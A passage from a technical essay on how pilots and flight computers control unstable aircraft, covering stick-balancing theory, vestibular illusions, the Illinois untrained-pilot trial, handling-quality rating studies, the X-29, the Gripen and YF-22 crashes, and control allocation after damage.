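A controller that responds to the tilt and its rate of change, both after a delay T, can balance the stick only if pT is less than √2, or about 1.41. Putting in the formula for p gives the shortest stick such a controller could manage:

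shortest length ≈ 0.75·g·T²

This comes to about 66 centimetres for a delay of 0.3 seconds and 29 centimetres for 0.2 seconds. Because the delay is squared, a person whose delay is 50% longer needs a stick more than twice as long. Leong and Doyle attribute the advantage of trained balancers to a shorter delay, but better prediction of the stick's motion could also explain it. Their paper can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains theory and demonstrations to try at home but no trials on participants.

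Where the person looks matters even more than the stick's length. The point at the effective length, two-thirds of the way up, accelerates sideways at exactly g times the tilt, whatever the hand is doing, so by watching it the person can see directly how far the stick has tilted. A lower point also moves with the hand. At one particular growth rate, the motions from the hand and the tilt cancel, so the point appears to stay still while the hand moves one way and the top of the stick moves the other.

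The closer that rate is to the stick's growth rate, the harder the fall is to see. Looking three-quarters of the way up the effective length triples the lowest possible peak, and looking a quarter of the way up multiplies it by about 14. With a 0.3-second delay, a one-metre stick watched at the three-quarter point is therefore almost as hard to balance as a 25-centimetre stick watched at the right point. The effect is easy to notice when a baseball cap, pulled low, hides the upper part of the stick from peripheral vision.

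Balanced sticks also sway at one to two cycles per second, where the theory predicts the peak. Shortening the stick or lowering the gaze makes the sway larger. This suggests that as a pilot's margin shrank, the wobble would grow before the pilot lost control.

These results fit the crossover model as long as the pilot's part of it includes lead. They also show that the model assumes the person can see the quantity that needs controlling. A poorly chosen display, or a poorly chosen point on the stick, can prevent a person from controlling an instability they could otherwise manage.

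### Corrections that come and go

In the crossover model, the pilot also corrects continuously. Zgonnikov, Lubashevsky and colleagues (2014), in *To react or not to react?*, tested this by asking ten volunteers to balance a virtual stick with side-to-side mouse movements. The simulated stick had no inertia, which made it a first-order divergence. They describe their study as the first experiment on human control of such a system, but the critical tracking task had used one in 1966.

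Each volunteer had a minute's practice and then three five-minute trials with a slow stick, then did the same with a fast one. The growth rate was about 1.4 per second for the slow stick and 3.3 per second for the fast one, which correspond to doubling times of 0.49 and 0.21 seconds. Nobody dropped the slow stick. Nine of the ten volunteers dropped the fast one, between 0.9 and 6.4 times a minute, and the two least skilled kept it up for ten seconds or less on average. The older volunteers tended to do worse.

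The delay equation predicts roughly that difference. With a 0.2-second delay, the strongest workable response is 4.9 times the weakest for the slow stick and 1.8 times for the fast one.

Volunteers kept the mouse completely still for 16% to 62% of the time with the slow stick and 10% to 42% with the fast one. Most let the stick lean, made a short corrective movement, and then stopped again, often while the stick was still visibly off centre. Pausing was evidently not a sign of poor control, since the volunteer who never dropped the fast stick kept the mouse still for 42% of the time, while the one who came closest to continuous correction dropped it 3.7 times a minute.

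Zgonnikov and colleagues argue that such pauses end partly at random, as wanting the stick upright competes with not wanting to interrupt its motion. The usual explanation is that the person waits until the error reaches a threshold. If that threshold varied randomly, the stick's angles when the mouse began to move should still cluster around one value. In their experiment, however, the number of movements fell off roughly exponentially as the angle increased, with many starting at large angles. The five most skilled volunteers also ignored small deviations that they could presumably see, since the less skilled ones responded to them.

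Their model reproduces the spread of angles and hand speeds, but its corrections all last about the same time, while real ones vary in length. It also omits the human delay, on the grounds that the delay only changes the size of the oscillations. That assumption is doubtful for the fast stick, whose tilt nearly doubles in 0.2 seconds.

The crossover model therefore describes an average. Its smooth linear response can match how a person's corrections relate to the error over several minutes, but it does not account for a good part of the actual hand movement, which engineers call the remnant.

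### What the senses detect

A person can only correct what they notice. The thresholds below are rough, since they vary between people and rise when someone is busy.

| Sense | What it detects | Rough threshold | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semicircular canals (inner ear) | Changes in the speed of rotation | A change of about 2° per second, built up over a few seconds | Slow rotation, and steady rotation after 10 to 20 seconds |
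| Otolith organs (inner ear) | The combined pull of gravity and acceleration | About 0.01 g | Whether the pull comes from tilt or from acceleration |
| Skin, muscles and joints | Pressure from the seat, weight of the limbs, vibration | Some hundredths of a g | Bank in a balanced turn |
| Eyes, with a visible horizon | Pitch, bank and heading | Less than 1° | Attitude, once cloud or darkness hides the horizon |

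The semicircular canals are three fluid-filled loops set at right angles to each other. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends a small flap, which produces the sensation of turning. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up, the flap springs back, and the sensation fades. When the turn stops, the fluid keeps moving for a while and the person feels a turn in the opposite direction.

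With a threshold of 2 degrees per second, the inner ear gives good warning only of divergences that leave a pilot too little time to respond. An attitude error of x degrees that grows at rate p is changing at p·x degrees per second, so the semicircular canals first detect it when x reaches about 2/p. At a growth rate of 6 per second, that is a third of a degree, and at 1.5 per second it is 1.3 degrees. At 0.1 per second, where the error takes seven seconds to double and the pilot has plenty of time to respond, it is 20 degrees.

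No human sense detects angle of attack, which drives the divergence when the static margin is negative. An aircraft with its nose 5 degrees above the horizon has an angle of attack of about 2 degrees if it is climbing at 3 degrees and about 8 degrees if it is sinking at 3 degrees, but the nose looks the same against the horizon in both cases. Pilots have to infer angle of attack from pitch attitude, from how heavy they feel in the seat, and, near a stall, from the shaking that often precedes it. Airspeed is not much easier to sense. Wind noise and the feel of the controls give pilots some indication of it, though in a fly-by-wire aircraft the designers choose how the stick feels.

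Vision makes up for much of this while the horizon is visible, and pilots may not need to see much of it. In *180-Degree Turn Experiment*, Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron (1954) mention an earlier experiment at the University of Illinois in which a fairly inexperienced pilot could fly reasonably safely with a very limited view outside. For his master's thesis, Kneller (1986) used the critical tracking task to test how the size of the visible field affected subjects' responses. Five subjects stabilised the simulated roll of an aircraft on a display up to 120 degrees wide while he increased the instability until they lost control.

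### The somatogravic illusion

Take away the horizon, and the otolith organs can mislead a pilot during an ordinary take-off. Pilots call the result the somatogravic illusion. It develops in steps:

1. The aircraft accelerates forwards, say at 0.2 g, as it takes off and climbs away into darkness or cloud.
2. The otoliths, which are small crystals resting on a layer of gel, lag backwards inside the pilot's head. They would shift in the same way if the head tilted back.
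3. Gravity and the acceleration combine into a single pull that points down and backwards, 11 degrees from the vertical.
4. For the first few seconds the brain has a reason to doubt the tilt, because the canals have not signalled any rotation. As the acceleration continues, the feeling of tilt wins.
5. The pilot now feels 11 degrees more nose-up than the aircraft really is, and pushes the stick forward.
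6. The nose drops, gravity adds to the acceleration, and the push makes the pilot lighter in the seat.

The apparent tilt is the angle whose tangent is the forward acceleration divided by the load on the pilot, both in g. If the pilot pushes the nose down and reduces the load to 0.8 g, a forward acceleration of 0.2 g feels like 14 degrees of tilt. This correction strengthens the sensation that prompted it, and the cycle can continue until the aircraft hits the ground.

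The illusion affects pilots of both stable and unstable aircraft, and it doesn't depend on slow reactions. Skill doesn't remove it, because an experienced pilot's otoliths work the same way as a novice's. Experienced pilots learn to fly by the instruments and ignore the feeling.

Turns produce a similar problem. In a balanced turn, the combined pull of gravity and the turn points straight down through the seat, so a pilot at 30 degrees of bank feels upright and only 15% heavier than usual. If the aircraft rolled into that bank slowly enough, the semicircular canals of the inner ear would not have detected the roll.

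### The Illinois trial of untrained pilots

The Illinois study shows how pilots without instrument training fly when they have to rely on these senses. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's foundation paid for it, hoping to find a simple way to teach such pilots to get out of cloud alive. The researchers recruited 20 pilots aged 19 to 60 who had never flown on instruments, even in practice, and had never flown the trial aircraft, a single-engine Beechcraft Bonanza, on their own.

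The experimenters deliberately made the test hard. Preliminary flights had suggested that the Bonanza was the most difficult of the light aircraft they tried, and they loaded it with its centre of gravity almost as far back as the rules allowed. They covered the artificial horizon, gyroscopic compass and rate-of-climb indicator, but left the turn indicator, airspeed indicator, altimeter and magnetic compass visible. Amber plastic on the windows and blue goggles on the pilot blocked the view outside but left the instruments readable.

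An instructor stopped each attempt once the aircraft reached what the researchers called an incipient dangerous condition, meaning a stall, a bank of more than 45 degrees, a speed above normal fast cruise, or an obvious and lasting loss of height or direction. All 20 pilots reached this condition on their first attempt, 19 in a "graveyard spiral" and one by pulling the nose up almost into a stall.

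Bryan and colleagues break the spiral into stages. The aircraft begins to turn, perhaps because of a gust. The pilot doesn't notice, or feels too disoriented to correct it. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the speed rises. The pilot notices the speed and pulls back, which tightens the turn, so the nose drops further and the pilot pulls harder. The instructor took over at 185 miles per hour, and the aircraft usually reached about 200 before it recovered.

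The times ranged from 20 seconds to 8 minutes and averaged 178 seconds. Seven pilots reached the dangerous condition within 65 seconds. The times ran from when the goggles went on to when the instructor intervened, so the average is not a life expectancy in cloud, although flying magazines and safety talks have presented it as one. A crash would have come later, and some pilots might have broken out of the cloud first or lasted longer with an artificial horizon in view. Bryan and colleagues concluded that untrained pilots could expect to survive their first flight in cloud only by chance, which goes somewhat beyond what a test with two of the three gyroscopic instruments covered can show.

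The pilots then had four lessons, except for two who had five, each with about 40 minutes in the air. In the final test, each pilot flew the full sequence of entering cloud, turning back and descending three times, and 59 of the 60 attempts succeeded. One pilot forgot to reset the power and sank to about 100 feet above the ground before the instructor spoke up. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the task, but a change from 20 failures in 20 to one in 60 is too large for that to explain much.

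The lessons taught pilots to let go of the control yoke, keep the turn needle centred with the rudder pedals, lower the wheels to add drag, reduce the power and set the trim to a marked position. The aircraft's own stability in pitch then let it settle at a slow speed. After the test, the researchers invited the pilots to try their own ideas, and two tried to damp the oscillations by hand as the aircraft settled. Their corrections came at the wrong moments and made the oscillations worse, so they let go again.

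That method depends on a positive static margin. In an unaugmented aircraft with a negative margin, taking a hand off the stick would start the divergence. The trial therefore did not test how fast an instability people can control. The Bonanza's spiral develops over many seconds, slowly enough for any pilot to control, but all 20 pilots still lost control because they didn't perceive what was happening or misread it. Some fighters now carry automatic ground-collision avoidance, which can intervene in the last stage of such a spiral.

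The researchers also described a second kind of accident, the "roller coaster", in which the pilot fixes on the altimeter or airspeed indicator, making the same mistake as a stick balancer who watches the wrong point. Both readings lag behind the aircraft's attitude, so the pilot can believe the aircraft is at the top of a climb when it is already diving. Each correction then makes the next swing larger.

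### A flight computer's sensors

A flight computer does not have these difficulties in cloud. Its gyroscopes measure rotation in all three axes to small fractions of a degree per second, and a steady turn gives the same reading after ten minutes as after one second. Vanes or pressure ports on the nose measure the angle of attack directly, and pressure probes supply the airspeed. The computer reads all these sensors many times a second, whereas a pilot has to look at one instrument after another.

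Like the otoliths, a flight control computer's accelerometers cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration. A computer that relied on them alone to find which way was down would make an error like the somatogravic illusion. Flight control computers avoid this by tracking the aircraft's attitude with gyroscopes and checking the accelerometers against that attitude estimate.

The air data are the weak point. Moisture, ice or damage can corrupt a probe's readings, and a control law responds to false readings as quickly as to true ones, as happened in the B-2 crash on Guam. A pilot who can see the horizon clearly has an independent check that the computer lacks. In cloud, the pilot has to judge between instruments that may share the same faulty source.

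### Risk, workload and acceleration

The ten volunteers dropped the fast virtual stick roughly 470 times in total, and each time the computer put it back upright. Being able to fail safely probably makes people bolder than they would be in an aircraft, and it gives them practice at recovering from near the limit that no pilot could get in flight. Fear can sharpen a pilot's attention or make the pilot grip the control stick and overcorrect, and an experiment on a screen cannot show which would happen.

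The tasks also involve one axis at a time, whereas a pilot controls pitch, roll and yaw together while navigating, talking on the radio and dealing with whatever caused the failure. If an aircraft's pitch error doubles every second, a pilot who reads a checklist for two seconds will look back to find the error four times as large. Illinois's instructors found that untrained pilots tended to fix on one instrument and ignore the rest, and they designed the lessons partly to reduce the number of things pilots had to attend to.

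The effect of practice is harder to judge. The volunteers with the virtual stick had a minute to get used to it before each set of trials, while a test pilot may spend hundreds of hours on one type of aircraft. People's scores on the critical tracking task level off after enough training, which suggests that practice cannot shorten the reaction delay below some minimum. Long training may still improve prediction, steadiness and the ability to share attention between axes, but an hour-long desk experiment cannot measure those improvements.

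The experiments also leave out acceleration, which partly helps the pilot. The inner ear senses rotation quickly, so a person who feels the motion may control a somewhat faster divergence than one who only sees it. Hard manoeuvring takes that advantage away. At 5 g an arm weighs five times as much, and vision starts to dim without a pressure suit or straining. Violent pitching can also throw the pilot's hand against the stick, adding unintended commands.

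## Simulator and flight tests of unstable aircraft

The Wright Flyer, the first powered aeroplane, was unstable in pitch, and Orville and Wilbur Wright flew it by hand. They made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The aircraft's elevator was in front of the wings, and its centre of gravity was well behind the neutral point. Fred Culick and Henry Jex studied the Flyer with wind-tunnel tests in the 1980s and estimated that its static margin was roughly −20% and that pitch disturbances doubled in about half a second. If those estimates are right, Embry-Riddle's description of the Flyer as "barely stable" overstates its stability.

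The Flyer therefore diverged about as fast as the slow virtual stick. None of the ten volunteers dropped that stick, so a practised person should be able to control the aircraft, though with little margin.

The flights fit that prediction fairly well. On 14 December Wilbur raised the nose too far and stalled after about three and a half seconds. The first flight on the 17th lasted 12 seconds, and the aircraft rose and fell throughout. Orville blamed the elevator, which pivoted so close to its centre that it tended to swing further than he had moved it. The last flight covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. It ended when the pitching returned and the aircraft hit the sand, breaking the elevator's supports.

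The Wrights reduced the difficulty over the next two years but did not remove it. In 1904 they bolted about 70 pounds of iron to the front of the aircraft to move its centre of gravity forward, and in 1905 they fitted a larger elevator further ahead of the wings. That October Wilbur flew for 39 minutes in an aircraft that later analysts still considered unstable. He was very experienced by the standards of the time, and he was flying slowly in clear air with no other tasks.

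### How test pilots rate an unstable aircraft

By the 1970s, aircraft designers had a practical reason to ask how much instability a pilot could handle. *Proposed Revisions to MIL-F-8785C Related to Flight Safety of Augmented Aircraft* (Schuler and Dahl, 1982) reports that airliner studies had found that the best fuel efficiency required a very unstable aircraft. Its stability augmentation could then fail no more than about once in a billion hours. With the centre of gravity a little further forward, a pilot could still fly home after a failure, so designers could accept a less reliable and cheaper system.

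Test pilots usually rate an aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (the pilot will lose control during the task). A rating of 6 means the pilot can do the task adequately but only with extensive effort, and a 7 means the aircraft is controllable but the pilot cannot do the task adequately with tolerable effort. Engineers therefore often set the limit of acceptability at 6.5.

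Boeing used that limit for its supersonic transport, which the United States cancelled in 1971. Kehrer, a Boeing engineer, plotted ratings from simulators and test aircraft against time to double, and chose six seconds as the shortest safe value, with some margin. Separate landing trials in a moving simulator gave 5.6 seconds in turbulence. In some of those trials the experimenters made the augmentation fail without warning, and the pilots generally rated the aircraft the same as, or better than, when it had been unstable from the start. If a disturbance takes several seconds to double, noticing the failure late makes little difference to the pilot.

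Other tests gave quite different answers. Several used variable-stability aircraft, whose computers make them respond like another aircraft while a safety pilot stands ready to take over. The table compares ratings for aircraft whose pitch disturbances all doubled in about two seconds.

| Test | Conditions | Worst or overall rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-33 jet trainer, in flight | Sensitive controls, some turbulence, landings to touchdown | 4 from one pilot, 6 from another |
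| Concorde, imitated in flight | Controls about one twenty-fourth as sensitive as the T-33's, simulated touchdown | 10 |
| Boeing simulator, smooth air | Sensitivity chosen by the pilots | 3.5 and 6 |
| Boeing simulator, heavy turbulence | Same aircraft as the row above | 6.5 and 6.5 |

The first two tests differed in several ways at once, so they can't show why one aircraft was tolerable and the other uncontrollable. Schuler and Dahl designed their own simulator study to separate the causes, and it produced the last two rows.

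### The Boeing landing study

The simulator did not move. The pilot sat in an airliner cockpit converted to resemble a single-seat fighter, and a television camera travelling over a model airfield supplied the view. The simulated aircraft was based on the F-111, a fighter-bomber. Three Boeing test pilots together made more than 140 formal evaluations. One had 29 years of test flying at the company, and the other two had more recent experience of military jets.

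Each evaluation consisted of three instrument approaches, in which the pilot first saw the runway at a height of 200 feet. The first was in smooth or nearly smooth air. The second added moderate turbulence and a hidden error in the approach guidance that put the aircraft 150 feet to one side, so the pilot had to swerve into line before landing. The third had heavy turbulence but no guidance error. The pilots rated the instrument approach, the final visual approach and the landing separately, and Schuler and Dahl generally used the worst of the three ratings.

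The researchers first moved the F-111's centre of gravity backwards, as a designer might. A shift of less than six inches, from 45.3% to 50.5% of the mean chord, cut the time to double from 7.6 seconds to 2.1. Moving the centre of gravity changes several other characteristics too, so they also built artificial aircraft in which they could change one characteristic and hold the rest constant.

For the quick pitching that matters in these tests, the aircraft's response to the stick is approximately

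pitch rate / stick = K · (s + z) / ((s − p)(s + a))

The growth rate p sets the time to double. The rate at which a second pitching motion dies away is a, z measures how quickly the flight path follows the nose, and K is the sensitivity of the controls. A criterion based on time to double accounts only for p.

Cutting the time to double from six seconds to two made almost no difference to the ratings when a was 2 per second, but made them clearly worse when a was 0.6 or 1 per second. Ratings deteriorated quickly once a fell below a value that depended on the time to double: about 0.7 per second for six seconds, 1.5 for four seconds and 1.8 for two. Schuler and Dahl concluded that time to double alone is an invalid criterion.

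Lag explains much of this. If a pilot makes corrections at a frequency of 2 radians per second, a motion that decays at 0.6 per second adds 73 degrees of lag, while one that decays at 2 per second adds only 45. The pilot has to make up for the extra lag with lead. The z term has the opposite effect, adding 73 degrees of lead when z is 0.6 per second and 45 degrees when it is 2.

Ratings got worse as z increased. However, Schuler and Dahl tried only a few values of z and wanted flight tests to confirm the effect, because pilots in a fixed simulator can't feel the accelerations that come with a change in z.

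Cutting control sensitivity to a quarter of the pilots' preferred value also worsened ratings by 1 to 3.5 points, and the pilots complained that the aircraft felt sluggish. This helps to explain the poor ratings for the simulated Concorde, which had very insensitive controls. Moderate turbulence worsened ratings by an average of 0.9 points and heavy turbulence by 1.6.

The three pilots differed by about a point either side of the average. One made small, smooth inputs and had the least trouble with unstable aircraft. Another let errors build up before correcting them, and the third made large, rapid corrections.

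Pilots gave similar ratings to the same aircraft characteristics in the simulator and the T-33, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably realistic. Schuler and Dahl thought any errors in the simulation would make the aircraft seem worse than the real one. However, the simulator pilots expected instability, while the T-33 pilots did not and were puzzled by it.

If an aircraft's other characteristics were good, a test pilot could land it at an acceptable workload when its time to double was two seconds. In heavy turbulence the same aircraft was borderline acceptable. With poorer characteristics, even a six-second time to double could be too short.

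These times are far longer than the theoretical limit of about 0.14 seconds for a pilot with a 0.2-second delay, mainly because the limit depends only on whether any stabilising response exists, while a rating reflects the effort of controlling the whole aircraft and landing it in a small area of runway.

Pilots also tire. Schuler and Dahl suggest that a pilot might control an aircraft with a given instability for five or ten minutes but not for an hour or more, which could rule out reaching a distant airfield after a failure. Their trials did not find the level of instability at which a pilot loses control regardless of the aircraft's other characteristics. They stopped at two seconds, where the ratings of the best configurations had hardly begun to fall.

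### Delay between the stick and the aircraft

Augmentation can remove the instability from the pilot's task, but filters, computers and actuators add delay between the stick and the aircraft's response. *Flying Qualities of Relaxed Static Stability Aircraft* (Hoh and Mitchell, 1982) compares two experiments in which pilots landed variable-stability aircraft with different amounts of delay. Pilots could touch down anywhere on the runway in one experiment, but had to make an aggressive sidestep and then land at a particular point in the other.

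Ratings fell much more steeply with delay in the second experiment. The difference in task alone could determine whether an aircraft met their recommended minimum for safety. Hoh and Mitchell called these sudden drops "flying quality cliffs" and argued that certification tests should include demanding tasks, because the drops may not appear in a routine landing.

The crossover model may explain this. With a stable aircraft whose stick commands pitch rate, a pilot with a 0.2-second delay can keep a 45-degree phase margin while correcting at up to 3.9 radians per second. If the control system adds 0.25 seconds of delay, that limit falls to about 1.7 radians per second. This is enough for a gentle approach, but a pilot who tries to correct as quickly as before will start an oscillation. Myers and colleagues tested this in tracking experiments with added delays and lags of up to 0.25 seconds.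 Their results supported the prediction that pure delay forces pilots to work at a lower frequency, and the pilots' opinions were sensitive to the length of the delay.

The US military specification of the time, MIL-F-8785C, allowed a delay of up to 0.10 seconds for the best class of handling, 0.20 for the next and 0.25 for the worst acceptable class. Civil rules were less settled. McRuer and Myers (1982), in the second volume of *Flying Qualities of Relaxed Static Stability Aircraft*, judged that analysis, simulation and flight had not yet produced enough data to resolve some of the main questions about heavily augmented airliners.

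### The X-29

The X-29 was far more unstable than the range that the rating studies covered. Grumman built two, and the first flew in December 1984. Each had forward-swept wings with a pair of canards (small movable foreplanes) just ahead of them. At subsonic speeds the static margin was about −35%. In the most unstable conditions, a disturbance doubled in 0.12 to 0.14 seconds.

Three digital computers flew the aircraft. Each calculated the commands from its own channel, and the system compared the results so that two healthy computers could outvote a faulty one. If the digital system could no longer be trusted, the aircraft switched to a set of analogue computers, which ran a simpler control law that still stabilised the airframe but gave less refined handling. An analogue backup also protects against common-cause failures, such as a software error that makes all the digital channels fail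 at once. The stick had no mechanical link to the surfaces.

Because the stability margins were so small, NASA's engineers measured them in flight. The control system added a small oscillation of gradually changing frequency to the commands, and computers on the ground calculated the phase and gain margins from the aircraft's response while it was still flying. The engineers compared these with predictions before clearing the pilot to fly faster. In the most unstable conditions, the phase margin was close to the 35 degrees that Stein had calculated. The programme was prepared to accept a measured phase margin as low as about 22 degrees, with room for the gain to change by a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

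A phase margin of 35 degrees leaves little room for extra delay. If the pitch loop crossed over at 15 radians per second, about 0.04 seconds of extra delay would have used it up.

If every computer on the X-29 had failed, the pilot would have had no controls. At high speed, where the growth rate was 6 per second, a one-degree error in angle of attack would grow to ten degrees in 0.38 seconds, probably overstressing the aircraft before the pilot understood what had happened, let alone ejected. On approach, where the rate was 1.5 per second, the same growth would take about 1.5 seconds. A skilled pilot with direct control of the canards might in theory have held the aircraft briefly in that condition, as the Wrights did with the Flyer, but the X-29 had no such control.

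The two aircraft made more than 400 flights without a total failure, which is good evidence that computers can fly such an airframe routinely. The flights are not direct evidence of what a human could do with one, since no pilot ever flew either aircraft without augmentation.

### Pilot-induced oscillation and rate limiting

A pilot-induced oscillation is a sustained or growing oscillation caused by the interaction of pilot and aircraft, not by pilot error alone. Some engineers prefer the term "aircraft-pilot coupling" because "pilot-induced" seems to blame the pilot. These oscillations can occur even in an aircraft that is stable without pilot input.

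In the Boeing simulator, the pilot with the most aggressive technique lost control of one configuration, which was close to neutral but slightly stable, while landing in heavy turbulence. He asked to repeat the run and lost control again. Later in the same session, the researchers gave him the same configuration without telling him, and he landed it easily, with ratings of 4 and 5. They checked the simulator and found no difference between the runs, so he had probably changed the way he was flying.

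Delay alone can cause such an oscillation, but rate limiting is often what turns a mild one into a loss of control. Suppose that a tail surface can move at up to 35 degrees per second and that the pilot is making corrections at 4 radians per second, or one cycle every 1.6 seconds. The surface can follow demands of up to about 9 degrees each way. If the demand grows beyond that, the surface falls behind. Once it is moving at its maximum rate all the time, its lag behind the demand is approximately

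lag = arccos(πR / (2Aω))

where R is the maximum rate, A the size of the demanded swing and ω its frequency. For a swing of 20 degrees each way, the lag is 47 degrees.

At this frequency, the pilot's 0.2-second delay adds 46 degrees of lag and an aircraft whose stick commands pitch rate adds 90, which leaves a phase margin of 44 degrees. Rate limiting adds enough lag to remove that margin. It also makes the surface peak at about 14 degrees instead of the 20 the pilot asked for, so the aircraft seems sluggish and the pilot naturally moves the stick further. This increases the lag, so the correction arrives when the nose is already swinging back and pushes it further in that direction.

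In an unstable aircraft, the pilot's commands and the stabilising feedback move the same control surfaces, which can move only so fast. Large pilot demands can use up the available rate and leave too little for the computers to stabilise the aircraft. The control system then responds later and more weakly, and both effects bring it closer to instability.

Schuler and Dahl found that augmentation requires faster actuators. Without augmentation, their pilots needed a tail that could move at about 20 degrees per second, but the augmented aircraft needed about 35 to avoid any loss of handling. The tail had to travel only about 5 degrees in one direction and 7 in the other. At 10 degrees per second, the aggressive pilot found even the stable version of the aircraft unflyable in moderate turbulence, while the smoothest pilot flew an unstable version without any drop in rating.

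Using the same control surfaces for pitch and roll can make matters worse. In the early simulator runs, a roll command sometimes moved one side of the tail while the other was stuck at its limit, so the nose pitched without a pitch command from the pilot. The pilots thought they had flown into a gust.

Easing off the stick often stops the oscillation, but that is hard near the ground, where most pilots would instinctively try harder to control the aircraft. In October 1977, the prototype Space Shuttle *Enterprise* began to oscillate as Fred Haise tried to land it at a precise point on a concrete runway. It settled after he eased off the controls, and the incident led NASA to study control delays in flight.

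### The Gripen crashes

The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter with a delta wing and canards, is unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds. The first prototype crashed on 2 February 1989 while landing at Linköping on its sixth flight. The aircraft began to oscillate in gusty wind on the approach, and the pilot, Lars Rådeström, could not stop it. It struck the runway and overturned, but he escaped with a broken elbow. Investigators attributed the accident to the flight control system, whose control laws had left too little stability for the conditions.

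Saab revised the control laws and tested them in the US Air Force's variable-stability T-33, the type of aircraft used to obtain some of the best ratings for unstable aircraft. Test flights of the Gripen resumed after about fifteen months.

On 8 August 1993 Rådeström was flying one of the first production Gripens in a display over central Stockholm. As he came out of a turn at low height, he moved the stick quickly and far. The control surfaces reached their maximum rate, and the resulting lag reduced the aircraft's stability. It pitched up, and his corrections came too late. He ejected, and the aircraft fell on an island close to large crowds, but nobody died.

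The Swedish accident board blamed the combination of large, rapid stick movements and a control system that strongly amplified them. It also found that the manufacturer and the customer had known such movements could cause a divergent oscillation, but had thought it so unlikely that they did not tell the pilots.

Saab's lasting remedy was a new kind of rate limiter in the control laws. With an ordinary limiter, a surface that has fallen behind the demand keeps moving in the old direction after the demand reverses, until it catches up. Saab's limiter reverses the surface as soon as the demand reverses, which removes most of the extra lag. This can leave the surface slightly away from the commanded position, so the control law gradually corrects the difference. The actuators are no faster than before, but rate limiting reduces stability much less.

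### The YF-22 crash

On 25 April 1992 Tom Morgenfeld was flying a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, low along the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California. He had selected afterburner for a go-around and was retracting the landing gear when the nose began to pitch up and down. After several oscillations the aircraft hit the runway on its belly, slid for well over a kilometre and caught fire. Morgenfeld had only minor injuries.

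Engineering accounts attribute the oscillation to several factors combined. The control law changed as the gear came up, so the same stick movement commanded a larger response. The engine nozzles were also swivelling to help control pitch. Morgenfeld was holding the aircraft close to the ground, which encouraged him to correct quickly, and his corrections drove the horizontal tails to their maximum rate, so each correction took effect late.

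For the production F-22, Lockheed's engineers revised the control laws for flight near the ground. They tested the new laws in flight on VISTA, an F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, before relying on them in the F-22.

In the Gripen and YF-22 crashes, the computers worked as programmed. They could stabilise the aircraft for small stick movements, but not once the pilot commanded more than the control surfaces could deliver. The pilot also could not directly tell that the surfaces had reached their limit, because the stick moved as freely as before. A similar conflict between a pilot's inputs and a control law contributed to the loss of an F-35 on landing in 2020.

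## Tests and emergencies with damaged aircraft

The Gripen and the YF-22 were undamaged when their pilots lost control. Damage makes the problem harder because the control law then has to fly a changed aircraft. A missing or jammed surface weakens the response to a command. Damage can also shift the trim, so that the pilot or computer must hold a constant correction to fly straight. An aircraft missing one side of its horizontal tail rolls when the pilot commands only pitch. Losing tail area also moves the neutral point forward, which reduces the static margin.

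A sudden loss of stability can destroy even an undamaged aircraft. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* cites the 1984 loss of a B-1A, a prototype bomber with swivelling wings. The crew changed the wing sweep without pumping fuel to rebalance the aircraft, and the control system could not compensate for the change in stability.

Engineers usually separate these effects with the equation

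dx/dt = A·x + B·u

where x is the aircraft's motion and u the positions of its control surfaces. B describes what the surfaces do, and A how the airframe responds to its own motion. A broken control surface mostly changes B, while a missing wing changes both.

### Control allocation with a missing tail surface

Control allocation is the calculation that shares a demanded turning moment among the available control surfaces. Take an aircraft with two tail surfaces, each producing 4 units of pitching moment per degree of movement, and a flap producing 2. If the control law demands 20 units, the three angles must satisfy

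4u₁ + 4u₂ + 2u₃ = 20

Many combinations do. A common choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared angles, which spreads the work and keeps any one surface away from its limit. It moves each surface in proportion to its effectiveness b:

uᵢ = bᵢ · 20 / (b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)

The squares add up to 36, so each tail surface moves 2.22 degrees and the flap moves 1.11. If the left tail surface breaks off and the commands stay the same, the other two surfaces produce only 11.1 of the required 20 units. Without the lost surface, the squares add up to 20, and the formula gives 4 degrees for the right tail surface and 2 for the flap, which restores the 20 units.

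A tail surface on one side also rolls the aircraft. Suppose that the left and right surfaces each produce 3 units of rolling moment per degree, in opposite directions. These moments cancel on the intact aircraft.

| | Left tail | Right tail | Flap | Pitching moment | Rolling moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 2.22° | 2.22° | 1.11° | 20 | 0 |
| Left tail gone, same commands | none | 2.22° | 1.11° | 11.1 | 6.7 |
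| Left tail gone, commands reallocated | none | 4° | 2° | 20 | 12 |

Repairing the pitch response has nearly doubled the unwanted roll. Ailerons that produce 6 units per degree could cancel it by moving 2 degrees, so a practical allocator has to solve for pitch and roll together.

Surface limits matter in larger manoeuvres. If each surface can move 25 degrees, the intact aircraft can produce up to 250 units of pitching moment and the damaged one 150. For a demand of 180 units, the formula gives 36 degrees of tail and 18 of flap. The tail stops at 25 degrees, so the total is 136 units. A better allocator would detect the limit and move the flap to 25 degrees too, but the aircraft would still be 30 units short. The right tail also moves almost twice as far as before the damage for the same demand, so it reaches its rate limit sooner.

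An unstable aircraft can tolerate less loss of control power. The computer on the violently unstable aircraft described earlier could recover from an error of 8.9 degrees. With 40% less control power, that limit would fall proportionally to 5.3 degrees, even if the damage did not make the airframe less stable.

Small losses may need no reallocation. The same aircraft needs a feedback gain of at least 6 per second. If its control law had a gain of 20, losing the tail surface would cut it to about 11, which is still enough, but a gain of 10 would fall to 5.6 and the aircraft would diverge.

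### Detecting the fault

Before reallocating control, a computer must work out what has failed. It can compare the measured response with the response that a model of the undamaged aircraft predicts. In the example, the pitching moment is 8.9 units too small, which could mean that one tail surface has gone or that both have lost half their effect. The 6.7 units of unexpected roll show that one surface has gone, and the direction of the roll shows which one. Gusts, wrong weight figures and model errors can all produce similar discrepancies, so the computer must either wait for clear evidence or risk a false alarm.

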